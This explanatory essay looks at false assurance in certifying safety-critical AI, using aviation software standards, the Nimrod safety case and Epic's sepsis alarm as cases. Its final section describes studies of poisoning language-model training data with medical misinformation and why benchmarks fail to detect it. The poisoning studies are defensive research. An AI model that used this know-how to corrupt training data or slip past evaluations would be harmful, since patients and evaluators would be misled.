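# Certifying that AI is correct, and the risk of false assurance in safety-critical systems

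## What it means to certify a system that learns from data

Certification is the formal step in which an authority or an independent assessor declares that a product meets stated requirements. Airliners, lifts, pacemakers and railway signals all go through some form of it before the public may rely on them. The methods were developed for machines that people designed part by part, and later for software in which a person wrote every instruction. They are poorly suited to machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program derives its own rules from examples. Developers nonetheless use machine learning in hospitals and cars, and they want to use it in aircraft. Anyone who trusts such a system trusts some claim that it is correct, such as a test score, a driving record, a mathematical proof or a regulator's approval. Any of these can produce false assurance, which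 is more confidence in a system than the evidence supports.

### A lift door and its paperwork

A lift door must not close on anyone. In the old design, an infrared beam crosses the doorway at knee height. The specification, an exact statement of what the system must or must not do, requires the door to reverse within 0.2 seconds if something breaks the beam while the door is closing. Verification means checking that the system meets its specification, which a technician can do with a broomstick and a stopwatch. Validation means checking that the specification is the right one for the real use, which that test cannot show. If a child reaches in at chest height, above the beam, the door closes on the child's arm even though it meets the specification.

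Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that the lift door will behave as required. The inspector certifies the lift by signing its papers. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021), in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, define certification as a procedure in which an outside party vouches in writing that a product, process or service meets its requirements. Under that definition, a system can be certified even if its requirements are poor.

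In many industries the maker or operator must also write a safety case. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, guidance from Britain's Military Aviation Authority, gives the usual definition: a structured argument, backed by a body of evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. For the lift, the case would list the ways the door could hurt someone, describe the safeguard against each, attach the test records, and state the kind of building it applies to. The official definition also says the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018) deliberately omit those adjectives in *Explicate ’78*, because a document can be presented as a good safety case and turn out on inspection to be none of the three.

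### How airliner software wins approval

For about two decades, the main way to get software approved for commercial aircraft was to comply with a document called DO-178B, according to *Explicate ‘78* (Holloway, 2015). Its successor, DO-178C, was published in December 2011, and regulators recognised it in 2013. The amount of work it requires depends on the worst effect a software malfunction could have on the aircraft. Its levels range from A, for software that could cause a catastrophe, to E, for software that has no effect on safety and no objectives to meet.

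DO-178C consists largely of objectives and does not explain why meeting them should make software fit to fly. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the missing argument. At Level D, the least demanding level that has objectives, the argument is roughly that the software's high-level requirements faithfully refine the requirements handed down by the aircraft's designers, that the finished code satisfies those high-level requirements, and that the team planned, checked and tracked its work well enough for others to believe both claims. Level C adds a software architecture and a layer of detailed requirements between the high-level requirements and the code. Level B adds independence, which means that some of the checking must be done by people who did not produce the work being checked. Level A requires more independence and the most exacting tests.

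In practice, this produces a chain that an auditor can follow in either direction. In the lift, "reverse within 0.2 seconds" would lead to a detailed requirement, such as reading the sensor every ten milliseconds, then to particular lines of code, then to a test with a recorded result. The team must explain any line of code that can't be traced to a requirement. At Level A, the tests must also meet a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage, which requires testers to show that every condition in each decision in the code can change the outcome by itself. If the door closes only when the beam is clear and nobody is pressing the "hold" button, three tests are enough: one with both conditions true, and one with each of them false in turn.

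Holloway and Graydon observe that DO-178C places "foundational reliance" on a separate safety process and on the system requirements. If a requirement is wrong, a team that follows DO-178C exactly will produce software that implements the error.

Aviation's best-known number, one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, comes from that separate safety process. The Federal Aviation Administration's circular *System Design and Analysis* (2024) grades failures from those with no effect on safety up to the catastrophic, which cause multiple deaths (two are enough), usually with the loss of the aeroplane. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning that nobody should expect it to happen in the whole operational life of all aeroplanes of that type. The European guidance text *AMJ 25.1309* explains where the figure came from. Historically, aircraft had about one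 serious accident per million flight hours, and about 10 per cent of those accidents came from faults in the aircraft's systems. New designs ought to do no worse, which allows one such accident in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Nobody can check that total until all the aircraft's systems have been analysed together, so the text "arbitrarily" assumes about 100 failure conditions that could each bring an aircraft down. Dividing the allowance among them, as the International Federation of Airworthiness does in its account, leaves 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

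The figure is less extreme than it sounds. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, would fly 90 million hours in total. If all 100 conditions were exactly at the limit, the expected number of such accidents over that time would be nine.

Nobody tests software to show a failure rate of one in a billion hours, because a billion hours is more than 100,000 years, and the FAA doesn't ask for such a test. Its circular assigns probabilities to failures, such as a pump seizing, but not to errors, such as a mistake in a requirement. It relies on "development assurance" to deal with errors, which means planned and systematic work to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. Under the circular, designers also assume that any single component will fail, however unlikely that is, and make sure that the failure is not catastrophic. DO-178C is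 the software branch of development assurance. A Level A approval is therefore a judgement that people who worked this carefully probably left no fatal mistake behind, not a measurement of the failure rate.

### Why a trained network does not fit

Suppose the lift maker, worried about children's arms, replaces the beam with a camera and a neural network. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with adjustable settings, called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the network's outputs match the labels on a set of examples. The maker collects 200,000 photographs of doorways, labels each one "clear" or "occupied", and trains the network on them. The new specification is the one everybody wanted from the start, that the door must not close while any part of a person is in the way. No one knows how to write that specification in terms of pixels, which is why the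 maker turned to learning.

When a system learns from data, the auditor can no longer trace the chain all the way through. Tambon and colleagues describe this as a change from deduction to induction. Programmers used to write the rules, but now the system learns them from data, so a specification has to cover the data and the learning process as well as the code. An auditor can't find the line that makes the door wait for a child, because that behavior comes from the weights, and no particular weight corresponds to children.

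Measuring how much of the code has been tested does not help either. One photograph is enough to run practically every line of the network's program, because the program does little except multiply and add, and the weights determine whether it can tell a child from an empty doorway. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, points out that conventional certification often works through all possible paths of execution. A network may have millions of intermediate values, which give far too many combinations to enumerate. These values also have no assigned meaning, so an engineer cannot compare them with known facts about doors or people. Training is also partly random, so two runs on the same photographs can produce different networks. Tambon and colleagues reviewed 217 papers from 2015 to 2020 and concluded that no certification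 method, in the strict sense, yet existed for such software. Aviation bodies have since worked on standards for it.

A learned system can fail without any bug in the ordinary sense. Overfitting occurs when a system learns peculiarities of its development data and so performs worse on new data. If most of the empty doorways in the photographs had a grey carpet, the network may have learned to treat grey carpet as a sign that a doorway is empty. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build and test a system and the data it receives in use. For example, a network trained in offices and installed in a hospital will receive images of patients lying flat on trolleys. Makers try to contain this risk by stating an operational design domain, the conditions under which the system is meant to work, but someone still has to notice when the lift is operating outside those conditions.

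Other failures are caused by an adversary. In data poisoning, someone deliberately corrupts the training data to change how the trained model behaves. For example, a disgruntled contractor might add photographs of people holding yellow umbrellas, all labelled "clear". An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) reproduces a dashboard photograph in which changing a single pixel makes a network classify a red traffic light as green.

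### Four grounds for calling a system correct

The lift maker now has to persuade somebody that the camera works. The simplest evidence to offer is a test result showing that the network was right on 9,990 of 10,000 photographs held back from training. The result is indisputable for those photographs, but it is a reliable guide to next year's passengers only if the photographs resemble what the camera will see, the labels are right, and nobody tuned the network against the test set until the score looked good.

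Testing a network on a sample can put an upper bound on its error rate, at a stated level of confidence. Suppose the maker takes 3,000 fresh photographs and the network makes no mistakes. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5 per cent for an error rate of one in a thousand. The maker may therefore claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below one in a thousand. This claim depends on each photograph being an independent draw from the same source as the images the network will process in the lift. Three thousand frames from one afternoon's video don't meet that condition. The bound also applies only to the average error rate. If one passenger in 2,000 uses a wheelchair, the network could miss every one of them and still have an error rate below one in a thousand.

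Mathematical proof can cover cases that nobody has tried. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe formal verification as stating a precondition on the inputs and a postcondition on the outputs, then using an algorithm to try to show that every input meeting the precondition produces an output meeting the postcondition. The most common property is local robustness. Given a photograph *x* with the correct label *y*, it requires the network to answer *y* for every *x′* within a distance ε of *x*. A successful proof gives a robustness certificate, which is a mathematical guarantee that the output stays the same for every input within that distance. For the lift, a certificate might guarantee that changing each pixel of an "occupied" photograph by up to two brightness levels cannot change the answer to "clear", which covers more pictures than anyone could test.

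The formal proof covers only images close to one photograph, so it does not extend to a different child in a different coat. It also depends on the soundness of the verifier, the program that does the proving. A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true. Finally, the proof concerns only the network, whereas passengers are affected by the closed loop, the whole cycle in which the network's answer moves the door, the person reacts, and the camera records something new. Statistical bounds and formal proofs are both theory-based guarantees, which means they follow from a theorem if its assumptions hold. The theorem does not establish whether those assumptions hold.

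The last ground for certification is conformity with a process, which is the basis of DO-178C. The maker shows that competent people followed an accepted procedure, and offers this as evidence that the product is good. This assumes that the procedure achieves its purpose, which is hard to establish. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, grant that aviation software has a good safety record, but write that little is known about whether the standards "work", or even what that would mean. The record could owe as much to cautious design and backup systems as to the standards. It also comes from hand-written code rather than systems that learn from data.

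Real approvals mix these grounds. A safety case is supposed to combine them into one coherent argument, but it can also hide the fact that they do not form one.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, RAF Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight, and all fourteen people on board died. The accident did not involve AI. A Ministry of Defence project team and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished the aircraft's safety case the year before, after nearly four years of work. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the independent inquiry, put much of the blame on that document in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

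Fuel had reached a hot air duct in a bay next to a fuel tank, most probably after an overflow during the refuelling. According to the Military Aviation Authority, the duct and the valve that let the fuel out were both working as designed. The danger came from placing them so close together, which is the kind of hazard a safety case is meant to catch. This one listed a fire detection and suppression system that the bay did not have. It described the duct as in use only while the engines started, when it was hot throughout the flight. It gave the rate of leaks from a fuel coupling as one in a million flying hours, but by 2006 the operational fleet was having about one a fortnight. Any mechanic on the base could have corrected these entries, but hardly anyone there knew that the document existed.

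Haddon-Cave blamed a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for thirty years. The people writing the safety case thought they were documenting something they already knew, and the task turned into paperwork. Thirty years of flying is real evidence, but like a test result, it covers only the aircraft as it was and as it was flown at the time. British Aerospace had added the permanent refuelling equipment only around 1989, the airframes had aged, and the RAF was flying them harder. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture of a hot air duct on another Nimrod in 2004 should have been a "wake up call".

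The checking also failed, as the author, the customer and the independent reviewer of the Nimrod's safety argument had all left it untested. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", including the fatal one, and had deliberately kept the scale of this from its customer. The ministry's team later marked the fatal hazard "tolerable". QinetiQ, acting as independent adviser, signed off the work without having read any of the reports.

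In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they lulled people into a false sense of security. He called them invaluable when properly used and wanted to keep them, but under the name "risk cases", so that the author would start by looking for what could go wrong. He also quoted a railway inspector's complaint about auditors who chase paper trails and seldom ask whether the safety case itself is adequate.

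The Nimrod's reviewers could have done better, without special expertise, by asking exactly what claims the document contained, what grounds and assumptions they rested on, and who had checked them. The same questions apply to a hospital alarm, a driverless car or a theorem about a neural network.

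## A hospital sepsis alarm that did worse outside its maker's tests

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. One in three patients who die in an American hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Early antibiotics and fluids reduce deaths, but the early signs resemble those of many milder illnesses, so a few hours' warning would be very useful. In 2018 Epic Systems, a Wisconsin company that sells electronic health record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model, a program meant to give that warning.

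The model is a logistic regression, one of the simplest forms of machine learning. It multiplies entries in a patient's record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medicines ordered, by fixed weights, adds the results, and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. It recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff if it reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital. Epic fitted the weights to more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

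By 2021 the model had 170 customers, which together ran hundreds of hospitals. Epic already supplied records software to 56 per cent of US hospitals and health systems, so most buyers did not need a new supplier. Federal agencies also judge hospitals on their sepsis rates. And the medical news site STAT reported that Epic paid health systems up to $1 million for adopting its algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*.

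According to Epic's internal documents, the model had an area under the curve, or AUC, of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. Researchers prefer AUC to accuracy because sepsis is uncommon. If 7 per cent of hospital stays involve sepsis, a program that never raised an alert would be right 93 per cent of the time.

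### The first outside check

In June 2021, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* what they described as the first independent validation of the model. They went back through 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019, and compared the model's scores with a definition of sepsis close to the one federal agencies use. The model's AUC was 0.63.

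Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. With the alert threshold set at 6, the model caught 843 of these cases and missed 1,709, or 67 per cent. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, 18 per cent of the total, so about one alert in eight was right. Of the 843 patients it caught, 183 had not received antibiotics promptly, so there were 38 alerts for every patient whose treatment the alarm might have sped up.

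Singh traced the gap to how Epic had labelled its data. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. Singh told the University of Michigan that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, and that the two sides differed over the definition. In the terms used for the lift door, Epic had verified its model against a specification that nobody had validated.

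Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It argued that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to flag many patients, and had ignored the tuning that a hospital needs to do before it switches the alarm on. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The argument about the threshold is weak. The AUC covers every threshold, and a higher one would have missed more than the 67 per cent of cases missed at this one. Michigan's hospital committee had also chosen 6 for its real alerts, which is within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic recommended. Epic's point about local tuning is fairer, and the company later built such tuning into the product.

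Epic also rejected the charge of secrecy, telling Fierce Healthcare that its customers could see the formula and the accuracy measurements (*Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*). A hospital with the staff to do so could therefore check the model, but outside researchers did not have the evidence behind a product used across the country.

### Alerts that followed the doctors

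Even the 0.63 overstated the model's performance, because it included scores calculated after doctors had begun to act. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 stays at the same hospital, 3,766 of them with sepsis. They noted when clinicians first ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, since any of these orders suggests that someone already suspected sepsis. In 85 per cent of the sepsis stays, at least one such order came before the patient met the formal criteria. The team then scored the model three times, cutting off the record earlier each time.

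| Predictions counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases caught | Share of alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

A hospital that evaluated the model on complete records would have seen an excellent score, but the model did no better than chance during the hours when a warning could have told a doctor something new. This problem is usually called label leakage, which means that the inputs contain information that gives away the answer. The model's inputs include antibiotic orders, and a patient on antibiotics for suspected sepsis is more likely to have sepsis.

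Leakage may not account for the whole drop, since records are also thinner early in a stay. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that did not use clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, so a good part of the decline probably comes from having less data. Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47, as one would expect if its predictions had depended on clinicians' orders. These results come from a single academic hospital, but the model also fell short of Epic's reported range elsewhere. A Northwell Health review of outside studies, described in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, found a pooled AUC of 0.65 for the sepsis model.

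Epic has responded by citing a 22 per cent reduction in sepsis mortality at Prisma Health and a 7 per cent cut in sepsis deaths at Yale. Deaths are the outcome that matters, and an alarm with a poor AUC might still reduce them by making staff more attentive in general. But hospitals often change their sepsis care in other ways when they install an alarm, and those changes could explain the reductions. An alarm that leads doctors to diagnose milder cases will also lower the death rate among sepsis patients, even if nobody's treatment improves.

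### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It replaced the weighted sum with a large set of decision trees, let each hospital retrain the model on its own past patients, and adopted Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version. The first model had done worst before clinicians placed an order showing they suspected sepsis. The new version improved on this, with an AUC of 0.80 to 0.90 when only scores from before that order were counted.

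Most of the patients the alarm flags still do not have sepsis. With the threshold set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had it. That threshold was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so one hospital's setting would be badly wrong for another. The analysis left out 30 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases because those patients met the criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available, when the model gives no reliable score.

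The labels are still a problem too. Sepsis-3, as the study applied it, counts an infection only if a clinician orders both a culture and antibiotics. An alert can prompt those orders, creating a closed loop in which the alarm helps produce the label that counts it as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates did not change after the switch to the new model, which is reassuring, although the old alarm had already been running at all four sites. The definition may also mark onset too late. In a survey reported in *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and on average would have started antibiotics seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time.

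As of August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals on the new version. More than 100 organisations were still using the original.

### What a test score can prove

Epic based its claim on a score. The bound for the lift camera applied only to a test on which the program made no mistakes, but a more general theorem applies to any score. Let *p* be a program's true error rate over all the cases it could meet, and let *p̂* be its error rate on a test of *n* cases. The theorem limits how often *p̂* can differ from *p* by ε or more.

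Take first the chance that *p̂* exceeds *p* by at least ε. For any positive number λ, this is the same event as exp(λ*n*(*p̂* − *p*)) reaching exp(λ*n*ε). A positive quantity can reach *a* times its average at most 1/*a* of the time, so the probability is at most the average of exp(λ*n*(*p̂* − *p*)) divided by exp(λ*n*ε). If the cases are independent, that average is a product of *n* factors, one for each case, and the statistician Wassily Hoeffding showed in 1963 that no factor exceeds exp(λ²/8). The probability is therefore at most exp(*n*λ²/8 − λ*n*ε). Choosing λ = 4ε makes this as small as possible, exp(−2*n*ε²). The same limit applies to errors in the other direction, so altogether

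P(|*p̂* − *p*| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2*n*ε²).

Call the right-hand side δ, the risk of being wrong that one is willing to accept, and solve for ε:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*).

For 10,000 independent cases and 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is about 3.69. Dividing that by 20,000 and taking the square root gives a margin of 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. With 95 per cent confidence, a program that errs on 5 per cent of the test cases has a true error rate between 3.6 and 6.4 per cent. The formula does not depend on how the program works or how many weights it has.

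The AUC has a similar bound, with 1/*m* + 1/*k* in place of 1/*n*, where *m* is the number of patients with sepsis and *k* the number without. For Michigan's 2021 data, the bound gives a margin of about 2.8 points. Some patients had several stays, so the cases were not fully independent, but that could hardly widen the margin to 13 points, the gap between 0.63 and the bottom of Epic's range. Chance in the sampling does not explain this gap, so the remaining explanation is that at least one of the theorem's assumptions did not hold.

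The bound assumes that the labels record what the user cares about. If "sepsis" in the data means "a doctor ordered antibiotics", the bound holds for predicting antibiotic orders rather than sepsis. It also assumes that test cases and future cases come from the same source, but patients at three health systems from 2013 to 2015 were not a random sample of the country's patients in 2019. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, Epic's first model did worse where there were more sepsis cases, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients. Deliberately poisoned records would break the same assumption.

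Tuning weakens the guarantee, because the derivation assumes the program was fixed before anyone looked at the test set. If a developer builds 1,000 models in advance and picks the one that scores best, the bound still holds with 2,000/δ in place of 2/δ, and the margin for 10,000 cases grows only from 1.4 to 2.3 points. The problem is worse when the developer uses each result to shape the next model. Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an extreme case in 2015. A developer could score 1,000 programs that answer yes or no at random, all on the same 10,000 cases, then reverse the answers of every program that scored below half and have the whole set vote. Each program would do about 0.4 of a percentage point better than chance on those particular cases, purely by luck, and voting would combine these small advantages into a larger one. The combined program would score about 60 per cent on the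 test and 50 per cent on any other cases.

Ordinary developers are less extreme, and the damage in practice seems milder. When Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected fresh test images in 2019 for two benchmarks that researchers had reused for years, accuracy fell noticeably, but the models that scored best on the old tests mostly scored best on the new ones too. The team attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder images. Even so, once a developer has tuned against a test set, the theorem no longer supports the 1.4-point figure.

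### Equal scores, unequal models

A clean test can also fail to distinguish between two models that will behave differently later. One sepsis model might rely on the level of lactate in the blood, and another on whether a doctor ordered a lactate test. At a hospital where doctors order lactate tests only for patients who look ill, both models might reach an AUC of 0.80. At a hospital that tests everyone on arrival, the second model would lose its main predictor because every patient would have a test order.

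Alexander D'Amour and colleagues, mostly at Google, named this problem underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on held-out data and nothing determines which one it produces. The researchers trained the same kind of network repeatedly, changing little more than the random numbers used at the start, and then ran "stress tests" outside the usual data. Networks that were nearly tied at detecting diabetic eye disease differed much more on images from a type of camera absent from their training. Models that predicted kidney injury from health records diverged when the researchers shifted the recorded times of day, which reflect hospital routine more than kidney health. The test-set bound was valid for all these models because it applies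 only to average error on data from the original source, so it doesn't cover the stress tests or adversarial examples.

PAC-Bayes bounds, a family of theorems that David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, remove one of the difficulties, the ban on tuning. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Before seeing the data, the developer fixes a prior *P*, a probability distribution over possible models. Training then yields another distribution, *Q*, from which the system draws its model. In a common form of the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ and for every *Q* at once,

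true error of *Q* ≤ training error of *Q* + √((KL(*Q*‖*P*) + ln(2√*n*/δ)) / 2*n*).

The KL (Kullback–Leibler) term measures how far training has moved *Q* away from *P*. Because the bound covers every *Q* at once, the developer can tune freely and needs no separate test set, but the margin widens as the divergence grows. With 10,000 training cases and 95 per cent confidence, the margin is 2 points if *Q* never moves and 16 points if the divergence is 500. Once the divergence passes 20,000, the margin exceeds 100 points and the bound is worthless. For years, large networks had margins above that level.

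Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained useful error bounds for neural networks on handwritten digits in 2017, and María Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues brought the bound to within about a percentage point of the measured error there in 2021. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), by Marc Finzi and colleagues, extends closely related bounds to large language models, limiting the average error in predicting the next piece of text. These are serious advances, but they would not have helped with the sepsis alarm, because the bounds take the labels as given and assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

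### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016 Congress exempted certain programs that support clinical decisions, and the FDA has since issued guidance on which programs are exempt. Epic's tool had no FDA clearance when MedTech Dive covered the 2022 guidance, which one expert read as treating a sepsis risk score as a device. The FDA revised that guidance in January 2026. According to the National Law Review, supporting "time-critical decision making" no longer makes software a device by itself, but the FDA still lists sepsis alerts among its examples of devices, according to the training provider CITI Program. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), saw no fundamental deregulatory shift.

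In 2024 the FDA authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore and, in doing so, created a category for sepsis software that does go through review. The category is class II, for moderate-risk devices, with "special controls" on top of the general rules. A later product can enter the market by showing "substantial equivalence" to one already on it. In practice, the maker submits software tests, a study of whether clinicians understand the display, a cybersecurity analysis, a clinical validation and a plan for monitoring performance after sale.

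The quality of clinical evidence for cleared AI devices varies widely. Daniel Windecker and colleagues reviewed the public summaries of 903 devices in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025). Just over half of the summaries reported a clinical performance study, and about a quarter explicitly stated that there had been none.

The FDA examines sepsis alarms more closely than that, but a recent clearance shows how much room for judgement remains. In April 2026 the FDA (2026) cleared a continuous alarm from the company Bayesian Health, after a study of 7,732 encounters at four hospitals in which physicians reviewed every record where a computer could not clearly rule out sepsis. The company had set its target in advance. The lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval had to exceed 80 per cent, both for catching sepsis and for staying quiet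 when there was none. The alarm met the target for staying quiet, at 89.5 per cent. It missed the target for catching sepsis, detecting 185 of 233 cases, or 79.4 per cent, with an interval from 74.2 to 84.6. The FDA cleared it on the basis of "the totality of device performance".

Bayesian Health's alarm monitors every adult patient, whereas ImmunoScore, the product it had to match, is for patients whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture. Of the alarm's 1,895 flags, 11.7 per cent were correct. The study counted a flag as correct if it came within 24 hours before or after the onset of sepsis, so a flag on a patient who was already septic counted as much as an early warning.

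## Poisoned medical training data that benchmarks did not reveal

Epic's first sepsis model went wrong because of labels that hospital staff had recorded in good faith. Someone who wanted a medical AI to give dangerous advice could corrupt its training data on purpose. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are especially vulnerable because they are trained on more text than anyone can check, much of it copied from the public web. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in this text. Developers then turn it into an assistant with shorter rounds of training, known as fine-tuning or post-training.

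### A thousandth of one per cent

In January 2025 Daniel Alber, Eric Oermann and colleagues at New York University reported in *Nature Medicine* on an experiment in which they poisoned their own models. They worked with the Pile, a public collection of text that many developers have used for pretraining. According to TechSpot, they chose 20 topics each from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. About 4.5 per cent of the Pile's documents dealt with these 60 topics. In copies of the Pile, the team replaced 0.5 or 1 per cent of the material on one field with medical misinformation. They then trained models on these copies and compared their answers with those of models trained on the original.

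The poisoned models gave more false answers on the targeted topics. They also produced more harmful content on medical topics the team had not targeted, so testing only the targeted topics would have understated the damage.

The team then reduced the share of misinformation in the training data. Tangermann reports in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation* that replacing one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001 per cent) with false claims about vaccines increased harmful content by 4.8 per cent. TechSpot adds that at this share more than 7 per cent of a model's answers contained incorrect information.

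The evidence at the lowest dose is weaker than the headlines suggested. Carew, a physician who summarised the paper for other doctors, gives a P value of 0.038 for the increase, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 26. Carew also notes that the team used only one training dataset. Neither Carew nor Tangermann makes clear whether the 4.8 per cent is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If a clean model gave harmful answers 10 per cent of the time, the poisoned one would give them 10.5 per cent of the time if the increase is relative, or 14.8 per cent if it is in percentage points.

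The study matters for certification because the usual tests did not detect the problem. The poisoned models scored about as well as the clean ones on all five medical benchmarks the team tried. Neither rewording the prompts nor further training on instructions repaired the models.

The team had more success with a program that checks a model's answers against a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between named things (metformin treats type 2 diabetes, for example). The program picks out the medical terms in an answer and looks up the claimed relationships between them. In a simulation it caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content from poisoned models, according to Oermann's hospital, NYU Langone, and missed about one harmful item in twelve. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) gives the program an F1 score of 85.7 per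 cent, a measure that combines the share of harmful content caught with the share of flags that were correct. Together, these figures imply that about four flags in five were correct. That share would fall in ordinary use, where harmful claims should be rarer than in the output of deliberately poisoned models.

The check doesn't depend on how the model was built, and it runs on ordinary consumer hardware. But it requires trusting the graph instead of the model. TechSpot points out that even curated medical databases contain treatments that better evidence has superseded. A graph of simple relationships would also presumably struggle with an answer that names the right drug but the wrong dose.

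### Why the benchmarks missed it

Medical benchmarks consist mostly of exam questions from across medicine, so poisoning a model on one small topic barely affects its total score. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, ten of them about vaccines. If a clean model gets all ten right and a poisoned one gets all ten wrong, the score falls by one percentage point. This is smaller than the 4.3-point margin of error from Hoeffding's bound for 1,000 questions at 95 per cent confidence.

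A researcher with a clean version of the poisoned model could compare the two question by question and might spot the ten reversals. A hospital buying a model has no clean version to compare. Even with one, the total scores can be too close to reveal the poisoning. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained pairs of models on texts that matched except that one set contained false statements, then tested both models on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. A model trained on false capital cities scored 0.31 percentage points below its counterpart trained without the false statements, a gap that chance could easily explain. For false statements about the spleen, the gap was 0.21 points.

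Tian and Rizoiu found that asking a model directly about suspect facts can either overstate or miss the effect of false training data. They built a game in which a fixed rule picks a country's capital from eight cards, using only a model's answers to yes-or-no questions. After heavy exposure to false statements, eight models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100 per cent of direct comparisons. In the game, though, the false capital won only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with matching models exposed to true statements. With half the exposure, one of the smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 direct comparisons, which an auditor would have counted as passes. But the facts in those 15 cases accounted for 26 of the 63 game decisions that switched from the true capital to the false one.

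Capital cities are a simple example, and the game is an unusual way to use a language model. But clinical assistants are meant to support decisions, and an audit of the drug facts an assistant can recall may be a poor predictor of what it will recommend.

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, published in *Nature Communications* in October 2025, also reports similar benchmark scores for clean models and models fine-tuned on poisoned medical data. Its evidence is less clear-cut because the largest gap in scores was 6.5 points, which a careful tester might have noticed.

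### Two hundred and fifty documents

Alber and colleagues measured poison as a share of the training text. By that measure, bigger models look safer, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would need proportionally more poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They pretrained 72 models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data of each.

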